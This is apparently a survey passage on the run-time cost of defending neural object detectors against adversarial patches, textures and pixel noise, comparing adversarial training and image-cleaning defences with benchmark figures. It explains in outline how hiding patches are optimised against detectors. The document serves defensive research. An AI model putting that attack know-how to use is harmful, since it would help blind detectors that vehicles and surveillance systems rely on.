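# The run-time cost of defending object detectors against adversarial attacks

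## Detectors, attacks and how delay adds up

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Surveillance systems use detectors to find people, and autonomous vehicles use them to find pedestrians, signs and other traffic. Current detectors are mostly neural networks, and an attacker can compute a pattern that makes the network miss an object that any person would notice. This is called an adversarial attack. Many proposed defences do extra work on every frame, such as blurring suspicious regions or running the detector again on altered copies of the image. The extra work delays the result, so anyone choosing a defence has to weigh its protection against the harm a delay can do. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2025) gives the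 example of visual inspection in a factory, where a slow response may let a defective item pass unchecked.

### From image to boxes

Detectors come in two main designs. Ren, He and colleagues introduced the standard two-stage detector in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the image into a feature map, which is a coarse grid of numbers describing each neighbourhood of the picture. A small region proposal network slides over this map. At each position it starts from nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. It scores how likely each anchor is to contain an object of any class and adjusts the anchor's edges. An image of 1000 × 600 pixels has about 60 × 40 positions, or roughly 20,000 anchors. Pruning cuts these to about 2,000 proposals, and the 300 highest-scoring ones go to the classification head, which assigns each a class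 and refines its box.

In that paper's timings on a K40 graphics processor (GPU), the shared convolutional layers at the front of the detector took 141 ms, the proposals 10 ms and the remaining steps 47 ms. The shared layers therefore took over 70% of the 198 ms total. A defence that alters the image has to rerun these layers to compute the feature map for each altered copy, so each copy takes nearly as long as a full run of the detector.

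A one-stage detector skips the proposals. In the original YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues described in *You Only Look Once* (2015), a single network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. It predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities for each cell, so one pass through the network gives all 98 boxes. The base version ran at 45 frames per second on a Titan X GPU, with less than 25 ms of delay. Later versions work the same way but produce many more candidate boxes.

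Both designs tend to produce several boxes for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates at the end. NMS first discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold. It then keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next most confident box until none remain. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for autonomous driving, uses a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU threshold of 0.4. An attacker can make an object disappear just by pushing its score below the confidence threshold.

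NMS takes longer when a scene produces more candidate boxes, because there are more comparisons to make. On a GPU the effect is usually modest. In a test in *DETRPose* (2025), raising the confidence threshold from 0.001 to 0.25, which leaves far fewer boxes to compare, reduced the delay of two recent YOLO detectors by only 3.3% and 3.9%. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, do not use NMS. They evaluate a fixed number of prediction slots per frame, so their computation does not grow with the number of objects (*TrackFlood*, 2026). A defence that merges boxes from several passes may still need NMS, even with these detectors.

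### Patches, textures and pixel noise

Most of the attacks relevant here are hiding attacks, whose aim is that the detector should overlook an object that is really there. (Appearing attacks do the reverse and make the detector report an object where there is none.)

A patch attack confines the pattern to a limited area, such as a printed square on a sign or a shirt. Wu and colleagues write the attacked image as

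X_adv = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

where X is the clean image, P the patch, A a transformation that scales and places it, and M a mask equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. To find P, an attacker typically begins with a noisy square, calculates how each of its pixels affects the detector's confidence in the target, and changes the pixels to lower that confidence. Repeating this over many images, with random changes of size, position and lighting, gives a pattern that has a better chance of surviving printing and a moving camera.

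A texture attack covers the whole surface of an object. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of adversarial clothing: AdvTexture, which tiles a pattern across the garment so that it works from every side, and AdvCaT, which restricts the pattern to camouflage colours. Textures are hard to counter with any defence that looks for a compact foreign region to erase, because the texture covers most of the visible person.

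In a pixel-noise attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. The usual limit is the l-infinity bound, ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no colour value in the attacked image X* may differ from the original X by more than ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which allows a shift of at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That is about 3% of the range, and people rarely notice it. The attacker needs control over the image data itself, for instance through a hacked camera, and cannot carry out the attack with a printed shirt. Pixel noise still matters for physical attacks because developers often train robust detectors on it.

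### How to measure the protection

Average precision at an overlap of 0.5, or AP50, is the most common measure of detection quality. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Researchers accept predictions in order of confidence, highest first, and calculate precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found) after each one. AP50 averages the precision over the levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 100%. With several classes, researchers average AP50 over the classes and call the result mAP50. Differences between AP50 values are in percentage points.

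Zhang and colleagues measured how much attacks reduce the AP50 of an undefended Faster R-CNN. On clean photographs of people, its AP50 was 96.21%. A patch on a flat board (AdvPatch) lowered this to 36.99%, and a larger patch on a T-shirt lowered it to 8.93%. The detector scored 0.21% and 0.32% against the two textures, but these tests used rendered figures instead of the photographs, which may explain part of the gap between patches and textures. One of the noise attacks reduced AP50 to 12.25%.

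The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of frames in which the attack achieves its aim. The definition of success varies between papers. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if no box overlaps the object, or if the box has the wrong class or is poorly placed. A good defence has a high AP50 and a low ASR. ASR covers only the attacked object, whereas AP50 also falls when the detector reports objects that do not exist. A defence could therefore achieve a low ASR by accepting detections with very low confidence, and the resulting false alarms would lower only its AP50.

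Both measures also depend on what the attacker knew. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. If the defence blurs regions of strong contrast, for instance, the attacker can search for a low-contrast pattern that still fools the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 defences, includes adaptive attacks as a separate test, alongside AP, ASR and inference time per image. Results against an older patch, computed without the defence in mind, show only how the defence performs against a weaker attacker.

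### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from receiving an image to outputting its final boxes, in milliseconds. Throughput is the number of images finished per second (FPS). If a system handles one image at a time, either can be calculated from the other, so 50 ms per image means 20 FPS. This no longer works when the system processes several images at once. For example, adding a second identical processor that takes every other frame doubles the throughput but leaves the latency of each frame unchanged.

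Slowdown is the latency with the defence divided by the latency of the same detector without it. Wu and colleagues use a related unit, λ, which is the latency of the undefended detector including NMS, so they can report latency without naming the hardware. A defence at 3λ takes three times as long as the undefended detector. In their set-up, a small YOLO ran at 66.9 FPS on a Jetson AGX Xavier embedded computer, so λ is about 15 ms if it processes frames one at a time.

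Batching is the main reason why throughput and latency part ways. A GPU contains a great many arithmetic units, and a single image may leave part of them idle, so it often pays to stack several inputs and process them together. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Symphony*, model the time for a batch of b inputs as

ℓ(b) = αb + β

where β is the fixed cost of invoking the network and α the cost of each additional input. A larger batch spreads β over more inputs, which raises the throughput. The latency of the batch grows all the same, and measurements in *A-GHOST* (2026) show how the bargain worsens with size: at large batches the throughput levels off while the latency keeps climbing. With a live camera there is also the wait. If a system collects four successive frames at 30 FPS, the first frame has to sit for 100 ms before the fourth arrives.

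### What a defence adds

The latency of a defended detector has three parts:

latency = preprocessing + time for k detector passes + merging

Preprocessing is whatever happens to the image before detection. A detector pass is one run of the detection network on one image, and k is the number of passes the defence needs per frame. Merging combines the resulting boxes into a single list. The time spent on detector passes usually matters most, and it can fall anywhere between two extremes.

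Running k passes in sequence takes k times as long as running one, and AdROD comes close to this. In its continuous mode, the latency is a fixed 1.63λ plus 1.148λ for each additional generated detector, where λ is the latency of one pass. With ten such detectors, throughput on the Jetson fell from 66.9 to 5.4 FPS. Each additional detector adds more than λ because the system also has to generate new network weights and transform the image each time.

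The alternative is to stack the k copies in a batch. All of them come from the same frame, so none has to wait for the camera, and batching can here shorten the frame's latency compared with separate passes. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, one pass takes α + β and k stacked copies take kα + β. If the fixed time β dominates because the processor has idle capacity, the stack takes little longer than one pass. But if α dominates because one image already fills the processor, the stack takes nearly k times as long, and batching saves almost no time.

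Real networks fall in between. Zhao and Georgantas found that batching could raise the throughput of ResNet-50, an image network often used as a detector backbone, by more than 200%, but that of the language model RoBERTa-B by only 26.5%. A stack of b inputs therefore takes less than b/3 times as long as a single input on ResNet-50, and about 0.79b times as long on RoBERTa-B. These figures are upper limits on the benefit because they leave out the time taken to transfer data to the GPU. The benefit also depends on the GPU having spare capacity when the frame arrives. In Zhao and Georgantas's simulations, where at most two batches shared the GPU, execution times reached about 1.5 times their normal value at the 95th percentile. A vehicle that runs several networks on one processor could well have the same problem.

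Suppose a detector takes 20 ms per image, a defence takes 4 ms to prepare its cleaned copies, and merging takes 1 ms. For the stacked copies, let β be 18 ms and α be 2 ms on a processor with idle capacity, and let β be 2 ms and α be 18 ms on a full one.

| Arrangement | Calculation (ms) | Latency | Slowdown | Throughput, one frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20 | 20 ms | 1.0 | 50 FPS |
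| One cleaned copy | 4 + 20 | 24 ms | 1.2 | 42 FPS |
| Five copies in sequence | 4 + 5 × 20 + 1 | 105 ms | 5.25 | 9.5 FPS |
| Five copies stacked, idle capacity | 4 + (18 + 5 × 2) + 1 | 33 ms | 1.65 | 30 FPS |
| Five copies stacked, processor full | 4 + (2 + 5 × 18) + 1 | 97 ms | 4.85 | 10 FPS |

The last three rows describe the same defence on the same detector, and all produce the same boxes, but their latency differs by a factor of three. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor guide to the delay. Slowdown can also mislead, because it depends on the speed of the detector. The 4 ms of cleaning that adds 20% to this detector's running time would add only 2% for a detector that takes 200 ms. Whether 33 ms or 105 ms is acceptable depends on the deadline of the system that uses the boxes.

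Defences differ in how much delay they add and when they add it. Adversarial training (AT) does all its extra computation before deployment, when developers train the detector on attacked images so that its weights resist attack. Latency therefore stays at λ. The simplest preprocessing defences add one cleaning stage and run the detector once. The wavelet defence ASD, by Zhang and colleagues, is a preprocessing defence with an adjustable delay. It finds suspicious regions with a discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which splits an image into a coarse version and local details at successively larger scales. It can either clean the image once and run the detector once, or clean several copies in different ways, run the detector on each and merge the boxes. Other defences run the detector many times on every frame. Some of these are certified, meaning that they offer a proof that no attack within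 a stated class can succeed on a given object. An on-demand defence runs a fast monitor on every frame and switches on slower protection only after an alarm.

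## Training the detector to resist attacks, at no cost per frame

Adversarial training keeps the latency at λ because it changes only a detector's weights, the numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs. Wu and colleagues list no added latency for adversarial training in their comparison on a small YOLO, where four other published defences took between 1.1λ and 96.6λ. Zhang and colleagues timed an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN at 22.5 ms per image on an RTX 3080 GPU, or about 44 FPS.

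This protection is also active on every frame, including the first one in which an attack appears, and it needs no monitor that could miss the attack. The extra computation is done once per model, during training. A camera at 30 FPS delivers about 2.6 million frames a day, so a run-time defence that added 5 ms to each frame would occupy a GPU for 3.6 hours a day per camera, for as long as the system runs.

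### The inner attack and the outer update

Ordinary training shows the detector labelled images and adjusts its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. Adversarial training attacks each image first. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, write the procedure as

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} [ l_cls(x + δ, y, θ) + l_box(x + δ, b, θ) ]

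Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image and δ for the added noise, which the bound ε keeps small. The class loss l_cls compares the predicted classes with the true ones, y. The box loss l_box compares the predicted edges with those of the true boxes, b.

The "max" is the inner attack. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any shift larger than ε, and usually repeats this several times. The repeated version is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The "min" is the outer update, in which the program holds the noise fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. It then has to compute a new attack, because the old one exploited weaknesses of the old weights.

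An attack on a detector can raise its class loss or its box loss while barely changing the other. An earlier method that Chen, Kung and Chen describe therefore computes one attack on the classes and one on the boxes, and trains on whichever gives the higher total loss. Their own method computes a single noise pattern to raise both losses. It caps the class loss and the box loss of each object, since one object with a huge loss could otherwise dominate the attack. It also averages the loss within each class before averaging over the classes. If 18 of the detector's reference boxes match pedestrians and two match a stop sign, this gives the sign half the weight instead of the 10% it would get from a plain average.

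Training is slow because every step of the inner attack needs a forward run through the network and a backward run to compute the gradient. *FROD* (Awais, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the class-wise method took 13.47 times as long as standard training on RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. A shortcut called free adversarial training removes most of the extra work by using one backward run to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, then updating the noise and the weights together. It shows the detector the same batch several times in a row so that the noise builds up, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. According to Chen, Kung and Chen, this can make training 7 to 30 times faster than the original procedure.

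### Starting from a robust backbone

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that a detector needs a backbone already adversarially trained as an image classifier. With such a backbone and a fast round of adversarial fine-tuning, their detectors resisted attacks much better than earlier ones, without any change to the network's structure.

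Inserting a robust backbone into a detector and then training as usual adds almost no robustness, because the training overwrites the robust weights. When Awais and colleagues tried it, mAP50 under a ten-step PGD attack on classification was 0.6%, against 0.01% with an ordinary backbone. Their remedy, FROD, retrains at most one of the backbone's four blocks. It also updates the batch normalisation statistics, which are running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal signals and that most detectors keep frozen. Neither change adds time to training or inference.

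On the Pascal VOC dataset, FROD raised mAP50 from 1.2% to 20.2% under an attack on the classes, and from 4.3% to 35.8% under an attack on the boxes. On clean images, mAP50 fell from 75.2% to 67.1%. Adding a short phase of adversarial training at the end raised mAP50 under the two attacks to 25.2% and 41.9%, but lowered it to 64.8% on clean images and brought training time to 1.91 times the standard. The reported training times exclude the training of the robust backbone, which FROD takes ready-made from other researchers.

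### What training on noise leaves open

The attacks in FROD and in the work of Chen, Kung and Chen are pixel noise. Zhang and colleagues found that a detector trained on noise did much worse against printed patterns. They took the Faster R-CNN that Li, Chen and Hu had trained on noise and attacked it in six ways, optimising each attack against the trained detector. Its AP50 was 95.96% on clean photographs, and 93.31% and 94.38% against two imperceptible noise attacks. It fell to 55.46% against AdvPatch, a printed board, 39.59% against the AdvCaT camouflage, 29.08% against the AdvTexture clothing, and 9.59% against AdvTshirt, a larger patch on a shirt. The undefended detector scored less than one point lower against AdvTshirt.

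The size of the changes is probably the reason. This detector was trained to tolerate shifts of up to 8/255 in each pixel, whereas a printed patch can turn a black pixel white. Some of that tolerance evidently carries over to textures, against which the undefended detector scored below 1%, but it is not enough against the larger shirt patch.

The detector did far better when the attacker had not seen its weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on videos of people in adversarial clothing designed for an undefended Faster R-CNN. On 192 frames for each type of clothing, the adversarially trained detector scored 99.01% against AdvTexture and 100% against AdvCaT, compared with 0.23% and 5.94% for the undefended one. If the operator can keep the weights secret, adversarial training may therefore protect the detector much better than it does against adaptive attacks. However, the test covers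 six videos per attack, and an attacker could train a substitute detector with the same published method.

### Training on patches as well

A natural response is to put patches into the training images. Earlier researchers did this for image classifiers, which usually look at one object at a time. They searched for the most damaging position by trial and error, and the cost multiplies when an image contains many objects. By the formula in the appendix to *PBCAT* (2025), one such method would need 250 forward and backward runs for a single training step on an image with five objects, if it tried four positions in each of ten rounds. PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, needs one. It works as follows:

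1. Each labelled object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The program picks a random position near the centre of the object's box, because with a fixed position the detector could learn to read the box off the patch.
2. The patch is a square with a side of about 28% of the box's diagonal. The program divides it into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where the loss reacts most strongly to the pixels. The gradient from the ordinary backward run already contains this information.
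3. Within the chosen squares, pixels may change by up to 64/255.
4. The program adds faint noise of at most 4/255 over the whole image.
5. It updates the weights, the patch and the noise together, as in free adversarial training, and shows each batch eight times.

*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, reports the following AP50 percentages for Faster R-CNN. The attacker knew the trained detector in every case.

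| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pixel noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT loses less than one point of clean AP50 and gains at least 40 points against the patch and at least 56 against the textures. In the same tests, none of the ten defences without adversarial training exceeded 6% against either texture. The texture results are more surprising than the patch results because PBCAT never trains on clothing.

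The faint noise is essential. A detector that Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone scored 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than with no defence, and under 2% against both textures. Adding noise over the whole image raised these figures to 72.8%, 24.9% and 19.5%. Choosing the squares by gradient brought the rest of the improvement, mostly against textures. (For the complete method, this comparison gives 63.3% against AdvTexture instead of 60.2%, and Li and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.) Enlarging the training patches to resemble clothing did not work. In a variant with 16 squares, doubling the side of the patch reduced AP50 from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch and from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has nothing left to learn from.

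The benefit varies considerably with the detector, so developers cannot safely assume that the Faster R-CNN figures apply to other networks. On the one-stage FCOS, PBCAT scored 58.0% against AdvPatch, compared with 53.9% for standard training and 29.9% for training on noise. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, PBCAT scored 56.8% against AdvCaT but 16.8% against AdvTexture.

The training time is moderate for a research laboratory. On eight RTX 3090 GPUs, PBCAT took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR, compared with 34, 26 and 32 hours for training on noise alone. The extra time comes mainly from choosing the patch positions, which the current program does on the CPU. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 352 GPU-hours in total. At the rate given above, a stage that adds 5 ms per frame would use the same amount of GPU time on a single camera in about 98 days.

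### Taking turns with the attacker

PBCAT recalculates its patches throughout training. A simpler method is to paste a few finished patches into the training images. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tested this method with the attacker and the defender taking turns. They optimised a patch against an ordinary YOLOv10 and retrained the detector for 100 epochs, with a 25% chance of the patch appearing on each labelled person. Then they optimised a new patch against the retrained detector, and continued in this way through five hardened detectors. The first patch is called first-order, the second is second-order, and every patch after the first counts as higher-order.

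Bayer and colleagues tested four set-ups, making either one patch or three in each round and training on either the newest patches only or all patches so far. They measured AP for people, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than AP50. AP on clean images hardly changed, at 58% to 59%. Plain grey squares reduced the ordinary detector's AP to 52% just by covering part of the person, so only the drop below 52% is due to the adversarial pattern.

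With one new patch per round, this drop averaged 10 points and reached 16. Using three patches per round helped, but the detectors tended to forget earlier patches. For example, the second hardened detector resisted first-order patches less well than the first. Training on all earlier patches stopped the forgetting, but the hardened detectors only partly regained the level they reached with grey squares. Higher-order patches also did more damage on average than first-order ones. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone does not harden a detector sufficiently against such patches.

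That conclusion applies most directly to training on a small set of finished patches. PBCAT trains the detector on new patterns at every step and starts from a robust backbone, so it might hold up better over several rounds, though its published tests cover only one. Repeated retraining also takes a long time. Optimising one patch took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090, so three patches add more than ten hours to each round before the 100 epochs of training begin.

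### Objects the training did not cover

Wu and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector to resist patches on stop signs, then tested it with attacks on both stop signs and other objects. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Object and attack | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 19.0 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 18.7 |
| Traffic light, small patch | 44.3 | 23.4 |
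| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 48.3 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 61.4 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 50.4 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 64.6 |

The training works very well on stop signs. It partly protects traffic lights and cars, although attacks on cars still succeed more than half the time. It gives no useful protection for people. Clean mAP50 over all COCO classes fell from 56.2% to 53.9%, and it fell to the same value when Wu and colleagues trained against patches on people instead. A vehicle would need one detector that resists attacks on all these objects.

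One remedy is to train on every class at once, as PBCAT does with the 80 classes of COCO. Against small patches that covered 1% to 5% of each object's box, its AP50 averaged over all classes was 37.8%, compared with 30.7% for training on noise and 18.4% for standard training. The large gains against AdvPatch and adversarial clothing, however, were measured only on people.

### When the backbone has to change

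Latency stays at λ only if the trained network has the same structure as the one it replaces. This is possible for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, since robust versions of that backbone are available. YOLO detectors use their own backbone designs, and *PBCAT* leaves them out because, according to its appendix, those backbones lacked robust versions. Training a robust YOLO backbone on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, would have been a separate project.

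Zhang and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 on noise, but with its original backbone the detector had a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so they replaced the backbone with ResNet-50. The new backbone has different layers and may well take a different time per frame. It could be faster or slower, since a backbone's speed depends on the processor as well as on the amount of arithmetic, and they timed only Faster R-CNN. The choice of baseline can also hide the effect. If the original YOLOv8 took 10 ms per frame and the rebuilt one 14 ms, a developer replacing the old detector would see a slowdown factor of 1.4, but a paper comparing the rebuilt detector before and after adversarial training would report 1.0.

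The rebuilt YOLOv8 had a clean AP50 of 66.25%, nearly 30 points below that of the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on the same photographs. It resisted AdvTshirt much better, at 43.50% against 9.59%, but a detector that misses so much without any attack would be hard to justify in most applications. The patch training that Wu and colleagues and Bayer and colleagues used on YOLO keeps the original network, so it adds no latency, but its protection is narrower.

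## Cleaning the image before detection

A cleaning stage between the camera and the detector searches each image for the attacker's pattern, blanks it out or smooths it, and passes the altered image on. Because the detector itself doesn't change, a developer can protect one whose weights the supplier keeps secret, or a YOLO network for which nobody has trained a robust backbone. In their benchmark of patch defences, Zheng and colleagues tested the same nine cleaning methods with 11 detectors without retraining any detector.

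The delay is also easy to predict. The detector runs only once, so the latency is the cleaning time plus λ. For most methods, the cleaning time depends on the size of the image and hardly at all on how many people or cars are in it. Published cleaning times range from a few milliseconds to about 55 seconds per image.

### How the methods find a patch

The methods differ mainly in how much computation they do per pixel. Published timings usually cover a whole defence, so readers have to judge from its design which step takes longest.

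A **defensive frame** is a border pattern that the developer optimises in advance. The system places it around every image to counteract an adversarial patch without searching for the patch. According to published timings, this adds 13.1 ms on Faster R-CNN and 5.2 ms on YOLOv2. Because the same pattern is used for every image, most of this time is presumably spent running the detector on the added border.

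**Local gradients smoothing (LGS).** Patches tend to have more abrupt colour changes than their surroundings. LGS calculates the gradient at each pixel, meaning its difference from the neighbouring pixels, and smooths the regions where large gradients cluster. Zheng and colleagues replaced the smoothing with the plain fill used by other defences, because attackers now optimise most patches to be fairly smooth already. A 416 × 416 image has about 173,000 pixels, so even 100 operations per pixel make only 17 million, which a modern processor can finish in a few milliseconds. LGS nevertheless took 832 ms in the benchmark, probably because of how it was programmed. For example, the program may handle small windows of the image one after another.

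**Jedi.** This defence looks for regions of high entropy. The entropy of a small window is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of its pixels that have the value i. A window of plain sky has low entropy because nearly all its pixels are alike, whereas a patch full of different colours has high entropy. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, then extends the high-entropy spots to cover the whole patch. Finally, Jedi fills the region from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the pixels outside it. Jedi took 3.4 seconds per image. The entropy search needs a separate count of pixel values for every window, and the filling has to proceed ring by ring, so these two steps probably take much longer than the autoencoder.

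**Segment and Complete (SAC).** SAC uses a small segmentation network, a U-Net, to label every pixel as patch or background, then blanks out the patch. The U-Net shrinks the image to take in the context, then enlarges it to draw the outline. Running the U-Net accounts for most of the computation, and a GPU can process all the pixels in parallel. At 44 ms, SAC was the fastest defence in the benchmark, although it does far more arithmetic than LGS. Adversarial pixel masking is a similar design, in which developers train the masking network together with the fixed detector it will protect.

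**NAPGuard.** The cleaning stage is a second object detector, trained to find patches instead of people. *NAPGuard* (2024) notes that such patch detectors can serve as a preprocessing step for other defences. The benchmark fills the boxes NAPGuard returns, then runs the main detector. NAPGuard took 459 ms, against 62 ms for Adyolo, an older defence that adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2. Both run a patch detector once, so the difference may come from a larger network or from NAPGuard's extra run-time step, which suppresses natural image features so that patches resembling ordinary pictures stand out.

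**NutNet.** This defence needs no examples of adversarial patches. Its developers trained an autoencoder to rebuild pieces of clean images and to fail on anything else. At run time, NutNet splits the image into small blocks, rebuilds each one and paints over the blocks it rebuilds badly. The autoencoder accounts for most of the computation, but it is small and a GPU can process the blocks as one batch. NutNet took 71 ms.

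**PAD.** Patch-Agnostic Defense also works without training on patches. It looks for regions that are little related in meaning to their surroundings and have different image properties. It gets their exact outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a very large network that can cut out almost any object in a picture. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image with the ViT-L version of SAM. SAM is by far the largest component and probably the slowest.

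DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model twice, once to locate the patch and once to paint a plausible replacement. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step, and each step runs a large network. These repeated runs take up most of DIFFender's 12 seconds per image. The published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt part of the method, and the original might perform differently.

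(The wavelet-based ASD and the compression-based FD-JPEG also clean images before detection, and the next section covers them.)

### A benchmark of accuracy and time

Zheng and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs from two public datasets, INRIA-Person and COCO, and resized them to 416 × 416 pixels. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches. Eight methods produced a patch for each of the 11 detectors, and the other five produced patches for only one or two. In the main test, every person in the photographs carried a patch meant to hide them. The attacker knew the detector but had not optimised the patch against the cleaning stage.

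The table lists the nine defences from fastest to slowest, with AP50 for people in per cent. The lowest value is for the worst combination of detector and attack. Zmask, which is not in the list above, looks for unusually strong activations inside a neural network and masks the pixels that cause them.

| Defence | AP50 on clean images | Mean AP50 under attack | Lowest AP50 under attack | Time per image (ms) |
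|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – | – |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 | 44 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 | 62 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 | 71 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 | 417 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 | 459 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 | 832 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3,419 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12,240 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 | about 30,000 |

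All nine defences raise the mean AP50 by at least 25 points, and the best ones by about 45. Slower defences are not reliably better, as the rank correlation between time and mean AP50 is only about −0.07. NutNet and PAD protect the detectors almost equally well, but PAD takes over 400 times as long. DIFFender takes 12 seconds and does worse than SAC, which takes less than 0.05 seconds. Among the fast methods, a small increase in time can still be worthwhile. NutNet takes 27 ms longer than SAC and scores nearly 16 points higher.

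The slow defences spend much of their time drawing exact outlines and restoring the picture behind the patch, but neither seems to help the detector much. Against AdvPatch, NutNet's mask had an overlap score of 20.8% with the true patches, compared with 65.2% for NAPGuard's, yet the AP50 after cleaning was nearly the same, at 72.3% and 74.4%. Destroying part of the pattern is apparently often enough. Zheng and colleagues also compared three ways of filling the masked region. Black worked better than grey, and inpainting, which reconstructs the missing picture, helped some defences and harmed others. They conclude that slow, precise restoration is unnecessary.

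Better training data can improve a fast defence without adding delay. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on 60% of their images, and its average AP50 against the five reported attacks from the training set rose from 61.0% to 73.9%. The gains were larger against two attacks left out of the training set, from 4.2% to 71.3% for AdvCloak and from 34.3% to 64.5% for AdvTshirt. Retraining also improved NAPGuard by about 21 points against each of these two attacks, but it helped Adyolo much less, which still scored only 22.4% against AdvCloak. A developer who finds SAC too weak should therefore probably retrain it on more varied patches before moving to a slower method.

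Patches that look like ordinary pictures are hard for nearly all these defences. Two of the attacks use images of dogs that a generator has altered. These attacks are weaker than the abstract patterns, and an undefended detector still reached an AP50 of 73.5% and 71.2% against them. SAC changed these figures by less than 0.2 points, NutNet added 7.0 and 10.1 points, and PAD added 9.7 and 13.4. DIFFender lowered the 73.5% figure by 6 points. Adversarial clothing is a more serious problem for cleaning, as the tests in *PBCAT* showed.

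The same stage can protect against appearing attacks. In this test, AP50 measures how well the detector "finds" people who do not exist, so lower is better. AP50 was 35.4% on an undefended YOLOv2. NutNet and PAD each reduced it to zero on this detector and five others. SAC lowered it only to 18.2%, and Adyolo left it almost unchanged because Adyolo misclassified the patch as a person.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at different distances, angles and light levels, giving 540 frames. Most defences that had done well on digital images did well here too. PAD was the exception because it often misidentified people as patches and erased them, which let several much faster methods outperform it.

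### What cleaning costs when there is no attack

Most cameras will rarely or never see an adversarial patch, so mistakes on clean images matter a great deal. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard make almost none, because they have learned what patches look like and leave an image unchanged if they find nothing similar. NutNet and LGS look for anything unusual and sometimes paint over harmless background. NutNet lowers AP50 on clean images by 3.3 points, and LGS by 6.1. NutNet's loss ranges from about one point on Mask R-CNN to eight on YOLOv7, where it even lowered the mean AP50 under attack, from 65.1% to 63.7%.

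A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the frequency of attacks. Let p be the share of frames that contain a patch, and suppose that the average quality is a weighted mean of the clean and the attacked AP50. NutNet is better than no defence if

45.79p > 3.29(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 7%. It is better than SAC above about 17%, and better than NAPGuard only above about 85%. SAC loses nothing on clean images and so comes out ahead of an undefended detector at any p above zero, leaving only its 44 ms to consider. This treats every missed person as equally harmful. If an intruder wearing a patch does far more damage than an ordinary missed detection, NutNet could be worth using at a much lower p.

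### AntiStyler

Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *AntiStyler*, try to combine the speed of a small network with a method that needs no training. They borrow from neural style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. Style transfer describes the style of an image by Gram matrices. If F_ik is the response of feature channel i at position k, the entries of the matrix are

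G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Each entry in a Gram matrix records how strongly two channels respond together, wherever in the image that happens. The matrix therefore captures textures and colours but not shapes. Yankelev and colleagues found that adversarial regions produce much larger Gram matrices than ordinary regions do, and that an image of random noise does too.

The defence works as follows:

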